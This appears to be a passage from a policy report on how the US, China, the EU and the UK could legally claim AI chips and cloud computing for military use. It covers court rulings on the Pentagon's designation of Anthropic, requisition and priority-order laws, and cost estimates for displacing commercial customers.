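The designation also failed under the procurement law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read the law as covering secret attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, because Michael, the official who assessed the risk, was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin counted the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against the government, because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. A government that threatens a company with both will probably find either one harder to defend in court. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, so the ruling does little to clarify when a president may seize private property.

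Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, had filed a brief for the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That concern is reasonable, but Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

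The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during an active conflict. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that tried to block a wartime order for its chips.

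The Pentagon reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent. It read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean simply controlling or operating something skilfully, and judged Anthropic by its actions rather than its motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

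The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The 2018 law refers to "any person", while the law in the California case refers to an adversary. But the courts also differed in how far they deferred to the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) contrasts Lin's phrase "empty invocation of national security" with the appeals court's call for "more deference". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

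On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

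### How a ban could cost a developer its chips

If enforced, Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have threatened the company's computing power as well as its sales. Renting out chips is a commercial activity, and the companies that own most of the chips also work for the military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. SpaceX, which rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, launches military satellites.

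At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using computing power equivalent to about 1.2 million H100 chips, nearly all of it rented from cloud companies. In 100 days of 8-bit work, that capacity could do about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times as much as Astra's training run used. If cloud companies had obeyed a ban, Anthropic could have lost almost all of this capacity.

Those chips would have gone back to their owners, who could have rented them to customers other than the Pentagon. But the Pentagon could then have placed priority orders for them without displacing a paying customer. A ban followed by priority orders would have moved capacity from a developer to the military without a formal seizure.

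The government conceded in the California case that no law supported the ban, but the ban could still do harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly enforce such a ban by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it. Those companies would struggle to prove why they had lost the work.

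Cloud companies might not give in. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than the limit on the Pentagon's whole cloud contract. A large cloud company might well lose more by dropping Anthropic than by losing that contract, although it would also have to consider its other government work. SpaceX depends more on the government, yet it agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre in the same year as the ban.

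A ban could also reduce a developer's income, leaving it with less money to rent chips even if every cloud company were still willing to serve it. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's ban. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority describing the risk from Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors put it there. Amazon can therefore still rent chips to Anthropic, but it must keep Claude out of the systems it supplies to the military.

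The ruling's reasoning could still apply to cloud companies. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable counts as a risk. A cloud company whose terms barred certain military work might fit that description. Suppliers may normally turn down a priority order if the buyer rejects their terms, but the Pentagon could now threaten to exclude a cloud company that did so.

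That threat has a limit, because excluding a cloud company also means giving up its chips for military work. The Pentagon could exclude one hyperscaler if the others filled the gap. It could hardly exclude all five, which together own 71% of the world's AI computing power, while trying to gather enough chips for a very large training run.

### Priority orders for chips and cloud time

None of these cases involved a priority order for AI chips or cloud hours, but agencies may have placed such orders without publicity. The Pentagon puts priority ratings on hundreds of thousands of orders a year and seldom announces them individually. Some of those orders may include cloud time, since Rozenshtein reports regular use of the Act for IT services.

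An order that took 100,000 H100e from paying customers would be harder to keep secret, because the customers would notice. A small order that a cloud company could fill from idle chips might never become public.

Under the Energy Department's August rules, an order for AI chips could come from outside the Pentagon. The rules let officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, authorise priority orders for materials and services for approved programmes. The agency's laboratories use supercomputers. Officials must total the number and value of their priority orders each year, but the rules do not require separate figures for computing.

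The rules also cover equipment that several of the agency's programmes pay for together. If the equipment can't be divided without becoming useless, the whole item gets the highest rating held by any of those programmes. A tightly connected AI cluster could arguably qualify. If it did, and one of the programmes paying for it had a DX rating, the order for the entire cluster would take priority even over the Pentagon's DO orders.

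## What China, the European Union and the United Kingdom could do

The Chinese government has broader legal power over private AI chips than the US government does, but China has only about a seventh as many of these chips as the United States. The European Union can require some factories to prioritise urgent semiconductor orders, but it has no clear power over cloud computing. In an emergency, the British government could requisition a data centre for 30 days at a time.

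Countries other than the United States and China together hold 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. If they install chips as quickly as everyone else, they have the equivalent of 5.6 to 7 million H100 chips running. Even pooled, those chips could not complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months, and the EU and the UK hold only some of them.

### China's mobilisation law

China revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law in August 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on 1 October. The official text is in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Under Article 13, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can order full or partial mobilisation when something threatens the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". If the threat is direct and urgent,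 the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can start mobilisation measures immediately while reporting to the Standing Committee.

Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* quotes the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which thinks Beijing could invoke the law without a war. The term "development interests" is vague enough that it might cover a foreign blockade of AI chips.

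Once mobilisation begins, Article 49 gives the state a power similar to the American priority order. Companies that supply energy, equipment, materials, technology, data or software for military research and production must serve that work first. Computing time is not on the list, although officials could classify it as technology. The law defines military products as equipment, materials and similar goods, so a trained model does not clearly fit the definition. The same problem arises under some of the American statutes.

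Li Weihai heads the national security school at China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview with 佟 (2026), *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, Li said that the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law extends mobilisation to data support, network protection and the scheduling of computing power. The articles Li was explaining mention data services and "emerging fields" but not computing power, so including it is Li's interpretation. Officials may well share that interpretation, since the interview appeared on a Chinese military news site.

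### Taking the machines

The Chinese government can avoid the question of whether computing is a product or a service by taking the data centre. The April draft revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (NPC Observer, 2026), defines "civilian resources" as facilities, equipment, premises and other items that organisations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. A rack of AI chips fits that definition whether the company using it owns or rents it.

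Under the draft, a military unit states what it needs, and a government at county level or above requisitions the property, registers it and gives the holder a receipt. The government can have the property modified for military use. Afterwards it must restore and return the property, and pay for anything lost or beyond repair. A company that refuses can be fined and forced to comply.

A local mobilisation office in Nanjing described the current rules in much the same way, according to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026). Officials can take civilian resources only if stockpiles fall short. Household necessities are exempt, as are the essentials of care homes and similar institutions, but the office listed no exemption for commercial equipment. Compensation covers direct economic losses, so a cloud company might not be compensated for customers it lost while the army had its machines. In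 the United States, the laundry in Omaha won compensation for that kind of loss.

The final law adds expropriation to requisition. 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026) explains that the state returns what it requisitions but permanently takes ownership of what it expropriates. The power to expropriate is less new than some foreign analysts suggest, because China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows that an earlier law already provided compensation for both.

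China can also conscript people, which Title I of the US Defense Production Act does not allow. Under the draft law, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform "national defence service" if called on, and the age limits do not apply to people with special technical skills. The service must support military operations, deal with war damage or help keep order. Running a model for military planners would probably count, but it is less certain that spending months training a new one would. According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), telecoms and network-security companies must prepare for such service in peacetime.

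Article 26 of the final law requires companies to answer official surveys of resources the state could mobilise, and requires officials to keep the results up to date. If the surveys cover data centres, the Chinese government already has the kind of inventory that the US government stopped compiling in 2025.

### China's computing network

Some of China's large data centres belong to private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and others to the three big state-owned telecoms carriers. The government appoints the carriers' leaders and could probably redirect their chips without declaring mobilisation. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, told a US congressional commission that the mobilisation system covers both publicly and privately owned resources.

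Hoffman argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that Chinese law treats even a private developer's commercial model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, as an asset the state can mobilise. Taking a finished model is much easier than gathering the chips to train a larger one, because the military can copy the model and run it on its own machines.

The state is also trying to link the country's data centres. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, set up eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, partly to move work from the crowded east to inland provinces with cheaper electricity. Huawei's Horinger site and Alibaba's Zhangbei site are in these clusters. In May 2025 the industry ministry set a goal of connecting public computing capacity nationwide under common standards by 2028. China's current five-year plan has a chapter on the supply of computing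 power, algorithms and data (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, 2026).

The network is mainly meant to send separate jobs to whichever machines have room. That would suit inference and help officials find spare chips in a crisis. A single training run needs much more bandwidth between sites than separate jobs do. Delay is a smaller problem, because the programme aims for 20 milliseconds between hubs, about the same as in Nvidia's successful two-city test. Even if China requisitioned the chips, it would still have to make Huawei's work with Nvidia's.

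Experience with drones suggests that broad legal powers don't guarantee quick results. Domino Theory reports that China has about 70% of the world's capacity to make drones, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs. The main reason was that civilian companies were difficult to organise for military work. Computing power may be easier to mobilise because it is in fewer places and the military can use it remotely.

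China's small stock of chips is the firmer limit. If the state took half of the country's running chips for 100 days, it could do a training run of only about 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic.

### Priority orders in the European Union

Two EU laws let the European Commission, the EU's executive, put some orders ahead of others. The stronger is the Chips Act of 2023, which applies when semiconductor supply breaks down so badly that critical sectors can't get, repair or maintain essential products. The Commission must first propose declaring a crisis, and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, must agree.

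The Commission can then require factories to accept and prioritise orders for crisis-relevant products at a fair price. This applies only to factories with a special status under the Act, or to companies that accepted the possibility when they took public money. These orders override the company's other contracts. Defence is one of the critical sectors that can benefit.

A shortage of Nvidia chips could arguably meet the test if it hit essential services, but the remedy would not help much because Europe makes almost none of the leading AI chips. The Act deals with the supply of semiconductors and the materials for making them, and does not let the Commission claim time on chips that a cloud company has already installed.

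The other law is the European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2747 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), which has applied since May 2026. The Council must first activate an emergency mode, for up to six months at a time. The Commission then needs a separate legal act for each of the stronger measures, such as a priority-rated request, which asks a company to put certain orders first.

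A company can refuse such a request. The Commission can fine it only if it expressly accepts and then fails to carry out the request. An American priority order is compulsory, with a few exceptions.

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act aims to keep both goods and services available in a crisis, according to EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures*. But the law firm Houthoff's *Q&A Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* says the Commission can ask companies to produce or supply certain *goods*, so this power probably doesn't cover renting out computing time. It doesn't cover semiconductors either, because the Act leaves them to the Chips Act. A complete server might qualify as a good, so the Commission could perhaps ask a manufacturer to deliver servers early.

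In December 2025, the EU adopted the European Defence Industry Programme, which created a system for handling shortages of defence products across the Union. The system was designed for weapons, equipment and their parts, so it is at best an uncertain basis for demanding computing time from commercial cloud providers.

National governments have more power here than the EU, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. In France, for example, the Defence Code, as amended in 2023, lets the cabinet requisition any person, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the country's essential activities, its people or its territory. The cabinet can also do so to honour France's defence commitments to allies. The word "services" plainly covers cloud computing, while neither of the EU's laws clearly covers it.

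Governments in Europe could also use public supercomputers, but these are small by industry standards. JUPITER, which is in Germany and was part-funded by the EU, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each equivalent to roughly one H100e. In 100 days of 8-bit work at 40% utilisation, it could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixth of Astra's training run.

### Emergency powers in the United Kingdom

The UK has no standing law like the Defense Production Act. Its broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations only when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including requisitioning or confiscating property, with or without compensation.

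Several conditions make this a poor tool for a long training run:

- The regulations must be urgent and proportionate, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak.
- They must help to prevent, control or mitigate some effect of the emergency.
- They end after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire, so a 100-day run would need four sets and a 270-day run would need nine. Taking chips to run air-defence software during an attack would probably meet the conditions, but taking them to train a model that might be useful next year probably would not. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on other legislation.

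In a war, ministers might rely instead on the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown still holds without an Act of Parliament. The government used it in 1982 to requisition merchant ships for the Falklands War. Taking ships is a long-established use of the prerogative, but no court has decided whether it also covers data centres.

The UK government already allocates time on the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers, within its agreements with the universities that host them. It would therefore not need to requisition them. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had 5,448 GH200 chips when it opened fully in July 2025. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice what GPT-4 took to train but only 4% of what Astra took.

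In September 2025 Microsoft and the British cloud company Nscale announced plans for a site at Loughton, near London, with about 23,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The site would have a capacity of roughly 58,000 H100e, more than ten times that of Isambard-AI. The government would have to rent this capacity unless it used emergency powers.

### When the chips and their owner are in different countries

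At Sines in Portugal, Nscale owns AI chips that Microsoft rents. If Portugal, Britain and the United States all wanted them for military work, Portugal would be in the strongest position. Its police and courts can reach the building, and it can cut off the electricity. The other two governments would have to work through the companies:

| Party | What it could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
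| Portugal, the host | Requisition the site under Portuguese law | It would need people and software to run the chips |
| Nscale, the owner | Refuse a foreign government's order, or challenge a Portuguese one in court | It must obey a valid Portuguese order |
| Microsoft, the customer | Offer its rented time to the Pentagon if its contract allows, or withdraw its models and data | It can't keep the chips if Portugal takes them |
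| United States | Put pressure on Microsoft at home, or refuse export licences for more chips | Its priority ratings have no legal force in Portugal |
| United Kingdom | Put pressure on Nscale's managers in Britain | Its emergency regulations stop at its borders |

Congress can make American orders apply abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US authorities can demand data that American companies store in other countries. The Defense Production Act has no similar clause for computing capacity.

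The EU prepared for one such conflict in the Chips Act. If another country gives a priority order to a semiconductor company established in the EU, the company must tell the Commission. If the order seriously affects critical sectors, the Commission can respond with a priority order of its own. These rules cover only semiconductor companies, so they would not guide a cloud company at Sines.

The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows that a host government can have legal power over a company and still have to back down. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. Days later China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government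 suspended its order on 19 November. The EU never declared a crisis under the Chips Act, which suggests that the threshold for declaring one is high.

The United States could retaliate in a similar way against a European government that took American-owned chips, because it controls exports of new chips and American companies supply most of the cloud software. A host government would probably take that risk only in a serious emergency, when its allies might be willing to share computing capacity anyway.

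European governments also worry about the opposite case, in which the US government orders an American company to switch off its services in Europe. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest any such order in court. If it lost, it would have to choose between obeying American law and serving its European customers.

In the Gulf, the host government is in an even stronger position, because the UAE could give G42 orders about the chips at Stargate UAE without interfering with foreign property. OpenAI could respond by removing its models, which would leave the UAE with the computing power but not the software that makes it most valuable. The US government could withhold or attach conditions to licences for later chip shipments, but it has no direct way to make G42 use its chips for American military work.

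American companies in China have less protection. According to Domino Theory, Yang Tai-yuan, the chair of a Taiwanese security company, believes that Beijing could requisition or expropriate the assets of any business operating in China, including foreign-invested ones. A foreign owner could challenge a seizure in court, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

Beijing has much less power over the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It could order a Chinese company to use them for military work, and the company would find it hard to refuse. But the chips' owner could cut off the company's access within minutes, and US export rules might require an American owner to do so.

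## Military demand for computing, and what putting it first would displace

Most military uses of AI would need about 1% or less of the computing capacity running in the United States, and the Pentagon could buy that much without compelling anyone. But a state-run frontier training run using five million H100e for 100 days would take about a fifth of the country's running chips, cost roughly $50 billion at late-November rents, and interrupt work at several leading laboratories at once.

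### Four kinds of demand

"Military use" can mean running everyday AI services for staff, handling intelligence and operations work at short notice, training specialised models, or carrying out a frontier training run under state control. The Pentagon publishes little about how much computing any of these takes, but simple assumptions allow a rough estimate.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Usage at Meta is a high benchmark for how much they might use it. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. At that rate, three million people would need an average of 35 million output tokens a second.

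Epoch AI also estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 6 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. This assumes that each request has 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Those chips count as 8.6 million H100e, so at that rate the Pentagon's staff would need about 50,000 H100e, or 150,000 if all the staff worked the same eight hours. A larger model could require several times as many.

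Intelligence work's computing needs are harder to estimate because they come in bursts. If a command fed 10,000 live video streams into a model, at ten frames a second and 1,000 tokens a frame, reading all of it would take about 6,000 H100e, based on Epoch AI's figures. If analysing the footage took ten times as much computing as reading it, the total would still be under 70,000 H100e.

Specialised models take little compute to train by comparison. Adapting a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token to a trillion tokens of military material takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or less than a day on 10,000 H100e. Training a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the compute in GPT-6 Astra's run, would take about 15,000 H100e for 100 days.

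| Demand | Assumption | H100e needed | Share of 25 million running in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday services | Three million staff, as active as Meta's | 50,000 on average, 150,000 at peak | 0.2–0.6% |
| Intelligence and operations | 10,000 video streams, with analysis | 60,000–70,000 | 0.3% |
| Specialised model | 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 15,000 | 0.06% |
| State-run frontier run | 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days | 5 million | 20% |

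### What the Pentagon can simply buy

The Pentagon's cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), has a ceiling of $9 billion over about five and a half years, from December 2022 to mid-2028, or about $1.6 billion a year. At $2.95 an hour, the price of an H100 in late November, that would be enough to rent about 63,000 H100e year-round. The real number must be much lower, because the contract also pays for storage and ordinary computing.

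The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* notes that Pentagon work under the JWCC contract already runs on the same commercial servers and power supplies that industry uses.

In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed AI agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If all $800 million had gone to chip time, it could have rented about 15,000 H100e for two years.

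Outsiders don't know how much classified capacity exists today. The best public clue is Amazon's November 2025 announcement that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, including in its secret and top-secret cloud regions. Sites of that size filled with GB200s would hold about 1.6 million H100e, far more than the first three demands need together. But Amazon didn't plan to break ground until 2026, so little of this capacity can be running yet.

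The Army was also moving ahead with data centres and other projects in June, after a call for industry ideas drew 200 proposals, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026). Large sites take about two years to build, so the data centres are unlikely to help much before 2028.

None of the first three demands should need a compulsory order in normal times. Staff services can grow gradually under ordinary contracts, and a training run using 15,000 H100e would cost about $106 million. Intelligence work could need an order at the start of a crisis, when analysts want chips within hours and cloud companies have none free. The Pentagon could avoid needing one by paying to keep some capacity in reserve, much as it pays for aircraft that are usually on the ground.

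Of the military's demands for computing, only a frontier training run would probably require the government to use compulsion, because it needs millions of well-connected chips at the same time. The Pentagon would still have to pay the normal price for them.

### What an hour of computing costs

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists hourly rents of $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200 and $10.85 for a B300 on 28 November. The B300's rent works out at $4.29 per H100e.

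The H200's arithmetic is no faster than the H100's, but it costs more because it has much more memory, which inference needs. A military buyer who wanted chips for inference would therefore be competing for some of the most expensive capacity on the market.

| Rate per H100e-hour | 500,000 H100e for a year (4.4 billion hours) | 5 million H100e for 100 days (12 billion hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.95 (H100) | $13 billion | $35 billion |
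| $4.29 (B300) | $19 billion | $51 billion |
| $6.88 (H200) | $30 billion | $83 billion |

The B300 rate is the best single guide because most of the stock is new. It also fits what large customers pay. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*, citing a SemiAnalysis note to clients, puts SpaceX's bulk price for Blackwell chips at roughly $10 to $12 an hour.

All such prices are approximate. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Over 12 billion hours, that difference exceeds $9 billion.

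### Taking 2% of US capacity for inference

Two per cent of the American chips now running is about 500,000 H100e, roughly twice the total of the first three demands. OpenAI was using about three and a half times as much at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI slightly more. Renting the two per cent for a year at the B300 rate would cost $19 billion, twice the ceiling of the JWCC contract.

If the chips had been serving customers, the loss would be large. Based on Epoch AI's figures, they could produce about 350 million output tokens a second. That is enough for 30 million people, about the number of software engineers in the world, to use AI as heavily as Meta's employees do.

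Who lost access would depend largely on customers' contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by length of contract. Rentals of under three months often use leftover capacity. Smaller laboratories and AI start-ups mostly sign for one to three years, while the leading laboratories dominate deals of four or five years. These longer deals cover 50 or 100 megawatts each, and four 100-megawatt deals would supply the Pentagon's 500,000 H100e.

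Cloud companies would have good reason to protect their longest contracts, because they borrow against those contracts. Start-ups, university groups and other customers on short rentals would probably lose capacity first, followed by smaller laboratories whose contracts were about to expire.

The Pentagon could reduce the harm by spreading its purchases across smaller clusters, since inference doesn't need one large cluster. In late November, SpaceX's chief executive Elon Musk said that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Forty clusters of 5,000 Blackwell chips would provide the full 500,000 H100e.

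TMTPost reports that Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. Renting them all would meet a tenth of the requirement for $2.2 billion a year without displacing a current customer.

### Taking 5 million H100e for 100 days

A government training run on this scale would use nearly three times the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and about four-fifths of what the five leading laboratories were then using together. It would perform 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 34 times as many as Astra's run. The largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, in its 2024 forecast, would be about six times as large as this one.

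Scattered chips are so hard to join that the project would do better to take whole sites. Colossus 2, Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's site at Abilene, the QTS site in Cedar Rapids and Microsoft's site in Atlanta together have about 5.2 million H100e.

The burden would fall very unevenly:

- SpaceXAI would lose most of the capacity it has left, since it has already rented out Colossus 1. Anthropic and Cursor would lose their shares of Colossus 2.
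- Meta would lose about as much as its AI laboratory was using in total at the end of 2025.
- OpenAI would lose about a million H100e at Abilene, perhaps a seventh of its capacity, and would have to delay research or serve fewer users.
- Microsoft and QTS would have to turn away whoever uses their sites.

Google, the largest owner, and Amazon would hardly be affected. A company that kept its chips could gain several months on rivals that had lost theirs, so every owner would have a reason to lobby over which sites the government chose.

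The $51 billion rent is about what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in all of 2026. Epoch AI attributes the OpenAI figure, $50 billion, to testimony by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Buying two million B300s would cost about $85 billion at late-2025 prices, not including servers and buildings. A government that expected to do several training runs would save money by buying, but it would have to wait for delivery.

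The true rent could well be higher. Musk also said that some tightly connected clusters, the kind a training run needs, were getting more expensive. His company rents out such clusters and benefits if customers expect prices to rise, but his remark is consistent with how laboratories have been buying.

### Why displacement costs more than it did in 2025

Before late 2025, cloud companies had spare chips and cut prices to rent them out. A military order could often have used idle machines, with little effect on other users. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Renting 12 billion H100-hours would have cost $20 billion in October and $28 billion in March.

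By March, customers could hardly find capacity at any price. On-demand chips of every type had sold out, and customers had booked everything due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for a cluster of just 64 H100s or H200s, half had no capacity. SemiAnalysis brokers some rentals, so it knows the market well but also has a stake in it.

The main cause of the shortage was the growth of AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. Supply problems made it worse. Memory prices jumped early in the year, server makers raised their prices even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

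Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and calculated that Nvidia's newest chips could supply 6 billion for medium-length requests. At those growth rates, demand would overtake supply in about five months under the high estimate and just over three years under the low estimate. For very long requests of 128,000 tokens, supply was only 500 million a second, so a shortage may already have begun.

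These numbers are rough. The supply figure leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing power, but it also assumes that none of the newest chips are being used for training. Epoch AI doesn't know how large the models behind current demand are, and smaller models would need fewer chips.

Evidence from the autumn is mixed. Paid use of large models rose 79% between October and November, but the average price per token fell 39%, so spending grew by only 8% (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026). *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and chip rents also moved in opposite directions over the year. Some AI developers have begun subletting servers they don't need (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). So there is more spare capacity than in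 March, mostly in small blocks.

The rent also understates what displaced customers lose. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. If that held for all 12 billion hours, users would lose $250 billion to $500 billion of value, which is surely too high because many uses are worth little more than their price. In an open market, the customers with those uses would give up their chips first. But a priority order does not sort customers by how much they value the chips, so a hospital's scheduling tool could lose its chips while a better-protected customer keeps using them to make advertising images.

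### Clearances, contracts and moving the work

Most commercial AI sites are not ready for secret work. No federal rule requires background checks or clearances for everyone with access to an AI data centre, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Federal systems in commercial clouds must meet a government security standard called FedRAMP, but a site that serves only private customers does not have to. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for high-security data-centre standards for military and intelligence use, but nearly a year later nobody had produced them.

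Top-secret clearances have often taken more than six months, so a project that began vetting technicians the day it was ordered could finish a 100-day training run before they were cleared. The equipment may need checking too, because American data centres use circuit boards, optical parts and cooling components from China.

This matters less for pre-training than for intelligence work. A model can learn from public text in an ordinary data centre, and the main secret is its finished parameters. An intelligence system handles classified material from its first request, which is a strong reason to build dedicated sites for it. For the 2% example, the supply of cleared sites may therefore be a tighter limit than the supply of chips.

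Moving existing customers out would cause further delay. A laboratory can save a training run and resume it elsewhere, but only if it finds chips its software can use. Customers who serve the public need replacement machines working before they give up their current ones. Cloud companies would also need the government's payments to arrive on time, because many have loans that depend on the rent from displaced customers.

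Even an owner can struggle to make its own sites work together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says SpaceX ran into mismatched chips and delays on the links when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, and rented the site to Anthropic instead. A government project would face the same difficulties at sites its engineers had never run.

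### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work.

Under the law of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Moving military inference into a shared data centre could therefore endanger the civilian services in the same building. It is less clear whether a training run that would produce a useful model only months later would make the building a lawful target, but an enemy might attack it anyway.

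Sites in the United States are much harder to reach with drones or missiles, but an attacker could target their electricity and water supplies. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American energy, water and communications networks for at least five years. It concluded that they wanted to be able to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. The Pentagon would also be most likely to claim commercial chips during such a conflict.

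The usual protection is a second set of chips, power and cooling at a distant site. Military computing services that commanders rely on every hour need this backup, but a training run can do without it if it saves its progress often and a stoppage of a few weeks is acceptable. Full duplication would raise the 2% example from 500,000 H100e to a million, and the annual rent from $19 billion to about $38 billion.

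## Arguments for and against concentrating capacity in one project

Taking whole data centres away from their users for 100 days is hard to justify just to get a bigger model. Supporters of a national project make a strategic argument, which rests on four claims:

1. Far more computing power produces decisively better models.
2. The country with the best models gains a military lead.
3. Pooling chips gets there sooner than waiting for companies to buy more.
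4. A state project would protect its work better against spies and saboteurs.

### Who proposes a national project

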